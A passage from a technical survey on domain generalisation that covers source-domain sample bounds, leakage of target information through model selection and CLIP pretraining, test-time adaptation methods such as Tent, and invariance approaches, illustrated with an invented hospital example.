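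Familiar annotators may not explain the whole jump, though. Deng and colleagues developed a method that learns one vector for each annotator and another from the labels that person gave in training. Although it uses each annotator's identity, it reached 64.6% with BERT in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, far below 90.5%. On a different dataset, of hate speech, Deng and colleagues found that adding the annotator's identity number to the text lowered accuracy by 3 to 10 points, depending on the language model.

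Zhu and colleagues also kept the language models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. Profiles raised accuracy by less than one point with a linear classifier, but by 23 to 30 points with a small neural network. A linear classifier can learn that some annotators give higher ratings overall, but not that they react differently to particular words, so the large gain depends on combining the profile with the text. A test with new annotators would show whether these combinations carry over to other people.

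The Amazon experiment, on the star ratings from WILDS, is a proper held-out-domain test, with 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people for training and 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people for testing. The metadata were unlabelled texts from the target domain, as in the 2011 formulation. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, about as much as the spread between runs of pooled training (±1.1). Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. With fixed language models, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The gains are consistent but small, so either a person's writing carries little information about how they award stars or the model could not extract it.

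PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The researchers trained a linear classifier on three styles and tested it on the fourth, using fixed image models and a short description such as "a pencil sketch". They expected larger models to benefit less from the description. The gain fell steadily with size for the CLIP models, from 0.4 points to zero, but not for the DINOv3 models, where it was 1.6 points for the small model, 2.7 for the medium one and 0.8 for the large one.

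### The cost of not knowing the share of old patients

Even without concept drift, developers who lack target inputs may not know which rule is best, as the invented hospital shows. Suppose illness has probability 0.6 among old patients and 0.1 among young ones everywhere, and developers can use only a constant rule. If a share p of the target's patients are old, 0.1 + 0.5p of them are ill. Predicting that nobody is ill then has an error of 0.1 + 0.5p, and predicting that everybody is ill has an error of 0.9 − 0.5p.

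| Share of old patients, p | Nobody is ill | Everybody is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 (the hospital) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 (the geriatric ward) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If p could be anything from 0 to 1, "nobody is ill" has a worst-case error of 0.60 and "everybody is ill" one of 0.90, so developers who guard against the worst case choose the first rule. In the geriatric ward its error is 0.55, 0.10 more than the other rule's. A list of the ward's patients by age, without any diagnoses, would be enough to avoid this extra error.

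The average increase in error from not knowing p depends on how often such targets occur. If every value of p is equally likely, the rule "nobody is ill" has an average error of 0.35. Developers who learn p before choosing a rule can switch whenever p exceeds 0.8, which lowers the average error to 0.33.

Once the model can use age, "old means ill" is the best rule for every p, so the developers can choose it without knowing p. They still do not know its error, which is 0.1 + 0.3p and could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.40.

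### How many source domains are enough

If source and target domains are random draws from the same distribution, the sample size for generalising to new domains is the number of source domains, just as the sample size within one hospital is the number of patients. Developers can estimate a fixed model's average risk by averaging its error rates on n domains kept out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is within √(ln 40/(2n)) of the true value with 95% confidence. That margin is about 0.14 for 100 domains and 0.61 for five. It applies even if the error rate on each domain is known exactly, so collecting more patients per hospital does not narrow it.

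Dwork and colleagues study how many source domains a learner needs to achieve low risk on nearly all domains. They assume that some rule in the class has an error comfortably below τ on every domain. The learner measures each rule's error on each source and chooses the rule whose largest error is smallest. This rule has an error below τ on all the sources, but that may be due to chance.

The chance of this is easy to calculate when there are only a few rules. Suppose a rule has an error above τ on more than 10% of all domains. The probability that 42 random sources include none of those domains is below 0.9⁴², or about 0.012. For four rules, the probability that at least one bad rule passes is below 4 × 0.012 = 0.048. So 42 hospitals are enough to choose between the four rules on age with 95% confidence. With three hospitals, the same calculation only guarantees that the chosen rule fails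 in at most 77% of new ones.

Most classes contain infinitely many rules, so Dwork and colleagues replace the number of rules with the domain shattering dimension, which extends the VC dimension from single inputs to whole domains. A class shatters a set of domains, at threshold τ and with margin α, if for every division of the set into two parts, some rule in the class has error below τ − α on each domain in the first part and above τ on each domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

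With τ = 0.5 and α = 0.04, the four rules shatter the pair of domains made up of the hospital and the geriatric ward, because they produce all four patterns of good and bad. "Old means ill" is good in both, with errors of 0.16 in the hospital and 0.37 in the ward. "Young means ill" is bad in both (0.84 and 0.63). "Nobody is ill" is good only in the hospital (0.20 and 0.55), and "everybody is ill" is good only in the ward (0.80 and 0.45). Shattering three domains would require eight patterns, which four rules cannot produce, so the dimension is 2.

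Let g be the domain shattering dimension and n the number of source domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the chosen rule's error exceeds τ is at most of order

(g log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Up to a logarithmic factor, doubling the number of source domains halves the share of failures. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general, although their proof adds a few constructed domains to the original ones. Each source domain needs enough data to estimate errors accurately, but the amount required depends only weakly on n.

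For a class with VC dimension d, they show that g is at most of order d log(1/α). In the proof, shattering k domains requires 2^k rules, any two of which differ in error by more than α on at least one domain. A sample of order k/α² examples from each domain is enough to preserve these differences. Each rule must therefore label the combined sample of order k²/α² examples differently. A class with VC dimension d can label N examples in at most about (eN/d)^d ways, so k is at most of order d log(1/α).

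Any class with a finite VC dimension, such as linear rules on nine measurements, can therefore achieve low risk on nearly all domains with a finite number of source domains. The number needed can be far smaller than the limit if the domains resemble one another. But as α approaches zero, g can grow without bound even when d is 1, because tiny differences in error then count.

The guarantee is not useful in practice if no single rule does well everywhere. In the laboratory example, "ill" is wrong for 80% of patients in B and "healthy" is wrong for 90% in A, so τ would have to exceed 0.8. Even when the guarantee is informative, it does not identify which new domains the rule will fail on. It also does not apply if the targets come from a different population of domains, for example if all the sources are large city hospitals and the targets are rural clinics.

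### A guarantee for targets chosen by an adversary

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) address that last case in *Rural Readiness*. They ask what research hospitals can promise to rural populations whose data nobody has collected. They make no assumption about how the target relates to the sources, and an adversary may choose all the domains. No method can then guarantee a low error, because the sources might all be identical and the target quite different. The promise is therefore relative to what can be learned from the sources.

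The benchmark set contains every rule whose error is at most a threshold b on every source. The learned model must do at least as well on the target as the worst rule in this set, apart from a small allowance s. The only assumption is that at least one rule has an error of at most a on every source, where a is below b.

In the invented hospital, only "old means ill" (error 0.16) and "nobody is ill" (0.20) meet the threshold of b = 0.24. In the geriatric ward, "nobody is ill" is the worse of the two, with an error of 0.55, so the guarantee for the ward is 0.55 + s. Suppose the developers add a second hospital where 40% of patients are old. The errors there are 0.22 and 0.30, so "nobody is ill" exceeds the threshold and is ruled out, and the guarantee improves to 0.37 + s. A second hospital with the same age mix as the first would not have improved the guarantee.

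Developers cannot calculate these guarantees without target data, because they do not know how the remaining rules perform on target patients. A guarantee is useless if one of those rules is wrong about almost every target patient. In the earlier blood test example, all source patients are healthy, so the rule "nobody is ill" remains in the benchmark set. If all target patients are ill, that rule's error is 100%.

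The number of labelled source examples needed in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, is

b/(b − a)² × k(d + log(1/δ))

for k source domains and a class with VC dimension d. The first factor is 40 if a is 0.05 and b is 0.10, and 1,000 if a is 0.09, because it takes many examples to tell an error just below b from one just above it. The total grows in proportion to k because a single bad source is enough to exclude a rule, so the learner has to examine every source closely. By contrast, a learner that only has to do well on the k sources themselves needs a number that grows with k + d.

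A relaxed version keeps every rule that exceeds b on at most a share φ of the sources. A random selection of sources is then enough to find the rules that fail more often, and the total no longer depends on k:

b/(b − a)² × (d + log(1/δ))/φ

With 100 sources and φ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the strict requirement, but the promise is weaker because the benchmark set is larger. Suppose nine of ten source hospitals have 20% old patients and the tenth has 40%. The strict version excludes "nobody is ill" because of the tenth hospital. With φ = 0.1, the relaxed version keeps "nobody is ill", and the promise for the ward goes back to 0.55 + s. The relaxed version suits developers who suspect a few sources are anomalous, but it can discard the one source that resembles the target.

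*Rural Readiness* also shows that a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the number of source examples needed in the worst case. The sample helps only once its size reaches order (d + log(1/δ))/s², which is enough to train on the target alone. For d = 50, s = 0.1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives about 5,300 labels, up to a constant factor.

The theorem concerns the hardest combination of rules and domains. Real domains may be easier, so the theorem is consistent with the experiments in which Zeng, Liu and colleagues improved models with 32 target labels. But it does mean that a handful of target labels is not enough for a guarantee that covers every possible case.

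### No free lunch without a link between source and target

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can fail to generalise even with a tiny class of rules and perfect data. The setting has infinitely many possible inputs, two labels and no noise. The true rule belongs to a known class, and the learner sees the correct label of every input in a finite training region. It must then identify the rule exactly, so that it labels all other inputs correctly.

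Their no-free-lunch theorem covers every class with more than two rules. For any number M, there is a training region of M inputs from which no learner can identify every rule in the class. The proof uses only three of the rules. There are only two labels, so at least two of the three rules agree at each input. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair agrees on infinitely many of them. If all M training inputs come from that set, the data look the same whichever of the two rules is true.

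The same is true of the blood test example if the results have no upper limit. A million odd-numbered results, all labelled healthy, fit both the rule "never ill" and the rule "ill if the result is even", so they cannot show which is correct.

Allowing some error does not remove the problem. Suppose half of the patients have even results when the model is in use. The two rules disagree about all of them, so any model is wrong about at least a quarter of all patients under one rule or the other. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for every class with more than two rules, provided that each input has a positive probability in use. Random training samples do not help if they come only from part of the input space, even an infinite part such as all the odd numbers. But if every input has a positive probability in training, which is the support condition again, some finite sample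 size is enough for any finite class.

In the theorem, an adversary chooses the training region after seeing the class of rules. The result therefore does not settle what is possible for a particular pair such as photographs and sketches, and guarantees can still be possible once the relation between training and use is fixed. Yang and colleagues cite one for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and switch between a fixed number of states. If the true rule is an automaton with at most q states, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine the labels of strings of every length. With five states, strings of up to eight symbols are enough. The same set of automata has no such limit if an adversary can choose which strings come first.

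## What counts as having no target data

Domain generalisation assumes that developers build the model without data from the target. But in experiments, the target is usually a dataset that researchers already have, and information about it can reach the model without entering the training set. This information can influence the choice of settings or the design of the method, come in through pretraining, or arrive while the model is in use.

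### Choosing settings

Training leaves many choices open, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty and when to stop. Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three rules for doing this:

- **Source validation.** Developers set aside part of each source domain, merge these parts and choose the version that is most accurate on them. The rule assumes that the target resembles the sources.
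- **Leave-one-domain-out selection.** With k source domains, developers train k models with the same settings, each without one of the domains, and test each model on the domain it did not train on. They choose the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrain on all k domains. The rule assumes that sources and target come from the same distribution over domains.
- **Oracle selection.** Developers choose the version that is most accurate on labelled examples from the target.

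Developers can apply source validation and leave-one-domain-out selection before the target exists. Oracle selection needs target labels, so it breaks the premise of having no target data, even though no model trains on those labels. Suppose one setting produces the rule "nobody is ill" and another produces "everybody is ill". Source validation in the invented hospital would pick the first, whereas validation on labelled patients from the geriatric ward would pick the second. If developers can use only constant rules, training on the ward's data could not do better than using its labels to choose between these two finished models.

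Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect in DomainBed, their benchmark of seven image datasets. They trained 20 versions of each method for each target and used each rule to choose among them. The table gives average target accuracy for pooled training, IRM (which looks for relations common to all domains), and all nine methods together.

| Method | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
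|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Average of nine methods | 66.5 | 63.0 | 68.9 |

IRM outperforms pooled training under oracle selection, which uses target labels, but does worse under the other selection rules. Comparing a method tuned with target labels to one tuned without them can therefore be misleading.

More than half of the gap between source validation and the oracle comes from Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label varies by domain. There, IRM reaches 51.8% with source validation and 70.2% with the oracle. Without Colored MNIST, the average gap is about 1.2 points. Model selection seems to matter most when P(Y|X) changes, because source validation then tends to select models that rely on a relation that does not hold in the target domain.

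Leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than source validation, although its assumption is closer to the aim of domain generalisation. One possible reason is that it evaluates settings using models trained on one fewer source domain than the final model, and averages the results over only a few domains.

The oracle in these experiments was restricted. Each method could query the target only 20 times, once per version, and could not use it to decide when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that such results can be too optimistic, but can also be too pessimistic because the limit reduces the number of settings tried. They still do not accept these results as a valid benchmark. They consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

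### Years of tuning on the same test domains

Target information can also build up over many papers, even if every paper uses source validation. Researchers see which ideas raise the published scores on a benchmark and develop those further. Five of DomainBed's datasets (VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) date from 2013 to 2019 and have 22 domains in total, and researchers were still comparing new methods on them in 2024.

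*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one way target data can influence model selection even when the final selection follows the rules. DomainBed draws hyperparameter settings at random from a range that researchers fix in advance, and they may have chosen that range after seeing which values work on the target.

The range can greatly affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues changed it for one setting of MMD, a method that aligns features across domains, because its training loss did not fall with the old range. MMD's accuracy on DomainNet rose from 23.4% in the old comparison to 39.3% in their new one. They had also changed the pretraining and other details, but the accuracy of pooled training fell slightly, from 40.9% to 39.3%, so the pretraining is unlikely to explain MMD's rise. Their reason for changing the range was legitimate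 because it concerned only the training loss, but a researcher who had found the same range by looking at target accuracy could have reported the same improvement.

Luck adds to the problem. Suppose 30 methods are equally good and each published score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring one will score about one point above the true accuracy they all share. Later researchers may adopt that method as their starting point, but its lead would probably disappear on a new domain.

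Yu and colleagues measure the gain from oracle selection in a single experiment, a related effect to the inflation of scores through years of reuse, which they do not measure. They propose testing each trained model on several target domains, since one choice of settings then has to suit all of them. In two groups of domains from DomainNet and two from NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds, oracle selection raised scores by 0.07 to 1.26 points with one target domain and by 0.04 to 0.72 points with three. Part of this gain is luck, because they selected and scored models on the same labels. Testing on more domains reduces the problem, but researchers still get to know those domains over the years, and only new test domains can prevent that.

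### Pretraining on data that resemble the target

Most image models in these experiments start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. For years the usual choice was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs. If the target domain also consists of photographs, the model's accuracy there may come from ImageNet rather than from the source domains.

To test this, Yu and colleagues used the source data either to update the whole network or to train only its last layer. On the photographs in PACS, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and updating the whole network gave 97.4%, so updating the other layers on paintings, cartoons and sketches had added nothing. On the sketches, which look least like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, training only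 the last layer averaged 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for the whole network.

These results are consistent with a leak but don't prove one, because updating a network can also damage useful features it already has. The pattern reversed on OfficeHome when the network had learned from ImageNet's images without their labels, using a method called MoCo-v2. Training only the last layer then gave 43.4%, and updating the whole network gave 57.3%.

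Yu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from either random weights or weights pretrained without labels. Their protocol, which also uses two target domains at a time where the dataset is large enough, changed the ranking of ten methods. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a model's parameters during training, came first both before and after.

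Some of the other changes in rank mean little, because with a vision transformer the methods ranked second to sixth were within 0.2 points of one another. Pretraining without labels removes only part of the leak, because the network still learns from photographs that may resemble the target.

### Removing similar images from CLIP's training data

Web data make it harder to decide what counts as having no target data, because they contain almost every style of picture. CLIP, an image-text model, learns from hundreds of millions of images with captions. It turns each image and text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. To classify a picture, users compare its embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choose the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of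 the task.

CLIP is far more accurate on drawings than models trained on ImageNet alone. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether this is because its web training data contain near-copies of the test images. They found that LAION-400M, a collection of web images, contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%.

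They started from a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they removed every web image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was. The remaining web data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. They trained a new CLIP model on each reduced collection. ImageNet-R, the other test set in the table, contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet's classes.

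| Training data | Images | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 201.0 million | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 192.6 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images similar to ImageNet-R | 195.2 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without images similar to any of six test sets | 188.6 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing 8.3 million images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. The model trained on the remaining images still scored 30 points higher than the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not be the main explanation for CLIP's performance, and suggested the scale and diversity of the training data instead.

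### Removing a whole style

Some of the same researchers later tested a broader explanation. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed all the pictures they could identify as renditions, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, whether or not they resembled a test image. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers on 13,000 of them, and kept only images that the classifiers identified with high confidence. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP models on collections of equal size:

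| Training data, 57 million images each | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on an equally large random sample that included renditions. The two models were almost equally accurate on natural images, so neither dataset size nor a general loss of quality can explain the difference on renditions. The ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more natural images alone do not seem to close the gap.

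The two experiments led to different conclusions because they removed different images from the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the 2023 experiment removed very similar sketches of dogs but could leave less similar ones, as well as sketches of cats. Using their new classifiers, the researchers found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the reduced collection from 2023, compared with at least 7.9% of the original. About three quarters of the renditions that the classifiers could identify had therefore remained.

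*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on language models, has terms for this difference. In exact contamination, the training data contain copies of test examples. In semantic-level contamination, they contain examples with the same meaning, and in domain-level contamination, they contain other examples from roughly the same distribution as the test set. The 2023 experiment mostly dealt with copies and close matches, while the 2024 experiment dealt with the domain. Together, they suggest that CLIP does not need to have seen a particular sketch but benefits greatly from having seen sketches.

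The 2024 experiment is consistent with CLIP generalising to a new style to some extent. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The true figure without renditions could be somewhat lower, since up to about 2% of the "natural" images may be misclassified.

How broadly one defines the domain also matters. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) left a target style, such as sketches, out of CLIP's training data but kept other styles. CLIP did better on the missing style than when it was trained only on natural images. A model that has never seen a sketch may therefore have learned something relevant from clip art. Whether the clip art counts as contamination depends on whether the claim is about generalising to sketches or to drawings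 of any kind.

### Splitting benchmarks by what the model already knows

Retraining CLIP for every experiment takes a lot of compute. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, instead divided the target images in five DomainBed datasets by how well a pretrained CLIP model already matched each image with its correct label. They scored each match by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and its label, before any training on the source domains. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. Of the remaining images, those that scored at least 0.21 formed one group and the rest formed another.

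The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. CLIPood keeps the model close to its pretrained state during further training. The model in the last row also trained on labelled target data.

| Model | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

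Poorly matched images are harder for every model, including the one with target labels, so the change of domain does not explain all of the drop from 84.7% to 57.1%. A fairer measure is how far CLIPood falls short of that model, which is 6.3 points on well-matched images and 18.7 on poorly matched ones. Much of this shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Without it, the shortfalls are 0.4 and 7.6 points. Methods that look almost perfect on target images CLIP already handles well therefore have more room to improve on the rest.

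The score does not show whether the pretraining data contained an image or anything like it. An image can match its label poorly because the object is small, even if the web data contain thousands of similar pictures. The split therefore separates images by how well the model had learned them, not by whether it had seen similar ones. Teterwak and colleagues also used the settings recommended by each method's developers, who may have chosen them using the same benchmarks, so the problem of reuse may remain.

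### Making CLIP forget a domain

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to create unseen domains for a model already trained on web data. In their first test, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and measured its accuracy on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how much it differed from ImageNet, and CLIP did worse on datasets with higher scores (a correlation of −0.76). The part of the score based on class names also correlated with performance (−0.61), but the part based on images barely did (−0.10). The test therefore seems to measure how CLIP handles unfamiliar classes more than how it handles unfamiliar styles.

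In the second test, they made CLIP "forget" DomainNet, which has photographs and five kinds of drawing or graphic. They trained it until a classifier could no longer tell its internal signals for DomainNet images from those for random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 other images with captions to preserve its general abilities. Since this extra training also changes the model, the right comparison is with a CLIP model that had only the extra training:

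| Test data | Extra training only | Extra training and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of the 33 other datasets | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Average accuracy over DomainNet's six domains fell by about 9 points, and accuracy on the other datasets fell by about 4, so the forgetting was partly specific to DomainNet. It was also far from complete, since the model still recognised almost half of the sketches. A model that has partly forgotten a style may also behave differently in later training from one that has never seen it.

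Son and colleagues then trained the altered model on ImageNet with several methods. Their own method, CLIP-DCA, reached 62.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training. Some of this advantage came from the 595,000 captioned images, which were used only for CLIP-DCA in that comparison. Ordinary training with those images reached 57.5%.

CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 pictures in 512 styles, such as pixel art, and on descriptions of them by LLaVA, a language model that can process images. The pictures come from Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator trained on a large collection of images, and LLaVA contains a CLIP image encoder that had not gone through the forgetting procedure. Training on these pictures and descriptions could have restored some of the knowledge that Son and colleagues had tried to remove, although the pictures are few and their prompts name no object classes.

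Such pretraining is a problem when researchers credit the resulting accuracy to a domain generalisation method, or expect the same accuracy on images unlike anything on the web. Developers who want the most accurate model should still use the strongest pretraining they can get, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Recomputing normalisation statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation changes only the statistics in a network's batch normalisation layers. For each internal signal z, such a layer computes

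γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal, and γ and β are parameters that the network learned in training. Normally, μ and σ come from the source data. The adapted version computes them again from a batch of target inputs and leaves γ and β as they are.

This works well when the change is an artefact of measurement. Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the source hospital, and the target hospital's scanner adds 6 to every reading. With the old statistics, a typical patient's normalised value is 3, which the rest of the network would treat as extreme. With the new mean of 16, the value returns to 0.

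The adjustment fails when the change in the mean carries information about the patients. Suppose the signal is 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. In the invented hospital, where 20% are old, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the normalised value is 2 for old patients and −0.5 for young ones. The network predicts illness when this value is above 0.75. In the geriatric ward, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the adjusted value for an old patient is only 0.33. The network then predicts that nobody is ill, and its error rises from 0.37 to 0.55.

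Small batches are another problem. If a batch contains one patient and the signal is a single number, that number equals the batch mean, so the layer's output carries no information about the patient. Image networks also average over positions within each image, so they can still compute the statistics from one image, but those statistics describe that image and not the domain.

### Minimising prediction entropy

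Tent goes a step further and also adjusts γ and β. For each batch of target inputs, it

1. recomputes μ and σ,
2. calculates the predicted probability p_c of each label c for every input,
3. averages the entropy, H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c, over the batch, and
4. changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

Entropy is high when a prediction is uncertain. With two labels, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering entropy usually strengthens whichever label the model already prefers. This helps if most predictions are right, because clear cases can then shift similar but less certain ones towards the correct label.

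But low entropy does not mean high accuracy. A model that predicts the same label for every input with certainty has zero entropy. In the geriatric ward, a model that gives old patients a 0.6 probability of illness is exactly right, and minimising entropy would push that probability towards 1. If a vaccine has lowered the true probability to 0.3, minimising entropy would still push the prediction up from 0.6, further from the truth.

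*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) illustrates both the benefit and the risk. It compares three methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions. Tent improved accuracy the most on average, especially under the most severe corruptions. But when the model adapted to 256 batches in a row without a reset, accuracy rose steadily with the other two methods but not with Tent. One of those two only recomputes the normalisation statistics, so the instability probably comes from Tent's repeated parameter changes.

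Developers also cannot use entropy to tell when adaptation has gone wrong. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, another entropy-based method, on heavily blurred images that arrived one at a time. The runs differed only in their random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, while the other had a slightly lower entropy, 0.241, but an accuracy of only 34.6%.

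Many newer methods adapt only to inputs whose predictions seem reliable. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) checked one such selection on PACS against the true labels. The selection included 28% of the test images, and "only 15% were correctly predicted". Almost half of the selected predictions were wrong if the 15% is a share of all test images, or 85% if it is a share of the selected images.

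Test-time adaptation uses no target data during training, but it adapts the model to target data during use. In Blanchard's 2011 formulation, by contrast, the model does not change during use. Test-time adaptation can also bring in more target information than the method itself needs. Choosing the learning rate and batch size by accuracy on the target is oracle selection, and resetting the model whenever the domain changes requires knowing when that happens.

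### A description of the target

Sometimes developers have no examples from the target but know something about it, such as that the ward is geriatric and nine in ten of its patients are old. If age is the only input, this is enough to calculate the importance weights, which would otherwise require a sample of the ward's patients. A description can therefore replace unlabelled data, and if it includes how often old patients are ill, it can also replace labels.

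Image benchmarks raise the same issue. In Rotated MNIST, the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. A researcher who knows this could add rotated copies of the digits to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule this out because it relies on knowing in advance which change the model will face. They allow random cropping and colour changes for datasets of real images, where using general knowledge about how pictures vary is sensible. The difference is whether the knowledge is about possible targets in general or about the particular test target.

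Developers can also give the model the description of the target domain as an input at prediction time, as Zhu and colleagues did with the names of image styles. This is compatible with domain generalisation, because the model learned to use such descriptions from the source domains alone. If developers instead write the prompt "a pencil sketch of a dog" for CLIP because they know that the target contains sketches, they are adapting the model to that target. The prompt is useful largely because CLIP's pretraining data already included sketches with captions.

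### A definition in terms of data, stage and purpose

A result counts as domain generalisation if nobody used information about the particular target domain to pretrain or fit the model, choose its settings or design the method. That information includes the target's inputs, labels and descriptions, and earlier scores on it. Once the model is final, it may receive target inputs or a description of the target to make predictions, as long as its parameters and stored statistics stay fixed. Researchers may use target labels only to calculate the final score.

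| Information about the target | Stage | Purpose | Domain generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the same style | Pretraining | Fitting the model | Not if the claim is that the style is new |
| Earlier scores on the same target | Design of the method | Choosing ideas and ranges of settings | No, though hard to rule out on an old benchmark |
| Description of the particular target | Before or during training | Choosing training data or weights | No, this is adaptation from a description |
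| Labels | After training | Choosing a version | No, this is oracle selection |
| Unlabelled inputs | In use | Changing parameters or statistics | No, this is test-time adaptation |
| Unlabelled inputs or a description | In use | Prediction with a fixed model | Yes |
| Labels | After every choice is final | Calculating the score | Yes |

Data collected after a model is finished meet most of these conditions automatically, because nobody could have trained or tuned the model on them. But they can still resemble the pretraining data. A new hospital's scans, for example, may come from the same type of scanner as thousands of pretraining images. To rule this out, developers have to search the pretraining data or, as in the 2024 experiment with CLIP, train a model without the similar images.

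## Looking for what stays the same across domains

Without target data, developers can still compare the source domains. Invariance methods look for a property that is the same in every source and assume it will also be the same in the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. A model that relies on green backgrounds will misclassify a cow on a beach. Merging the two sets hides the difference between 80% and 90%, but a method that keeps them separate can treat that difference as a sign that the background is unreliable.

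### The argument and its premises

The argument for invariance has three steps, each of which can fail: some relation between inputs and label holds in every source domain, this relation will therefore hold in the target domain, and a model that uses only this relation will do well there.

A useful common relation may not exist. In the earlier laboratory example, the same test result required different predictions in laboratories A and B, and there were no other inputs. A relation can also be invariant but useless. If 20% of patients are ill in every hospital, giving everyone a 0.2 probability of illness is invariant but doesn't help identify who is ill.

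A relation can hold in every source and still change in the target. If 90% of cows stood on pasture in both countries, the background would look as dependable as the animal's shape. More photographs from the same countries would not help, nor would splitting one collection at random, since both halves would follow the same distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. The sources have to differ in the same ways that the target will, and developers cannot check this from the sources alone.

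Transfer also requires more than a stable relation. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that each image is produced by core factors, such as an animal's shape, and non-core factors, such as the background. They also assume that only the core factors determine the label, and that images are produced and labels determined in the same way in every domain. They prove that a model is optimal in the target if it depends only on the core factors, has the lowest possible loss on the sources, and the target contains no core factors that the sources lack. The last requirement is the support condition, applied to core factors instead of whole images. An optimal model can still be inaccurate, as the rule "old means ill" was in the geriatric ward.

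Methods also differ in what they try to keep the same across domains. Let Φ(X) be the features, the numbers that a network computes from an input X before its final classifier.

| What should be equal in all domains | Methods |
|---|---|
| The distribution of features, P(Φ(X)) | CORAL, MMD, DANN |
| The distribution of features within each class, P(Φ(X)\|Y) | Class-conditional versions of these |
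| The best prediction from the features, E[Y\|Φ(X)] | IRM |
| The risk | V-REx |

### Aligning features

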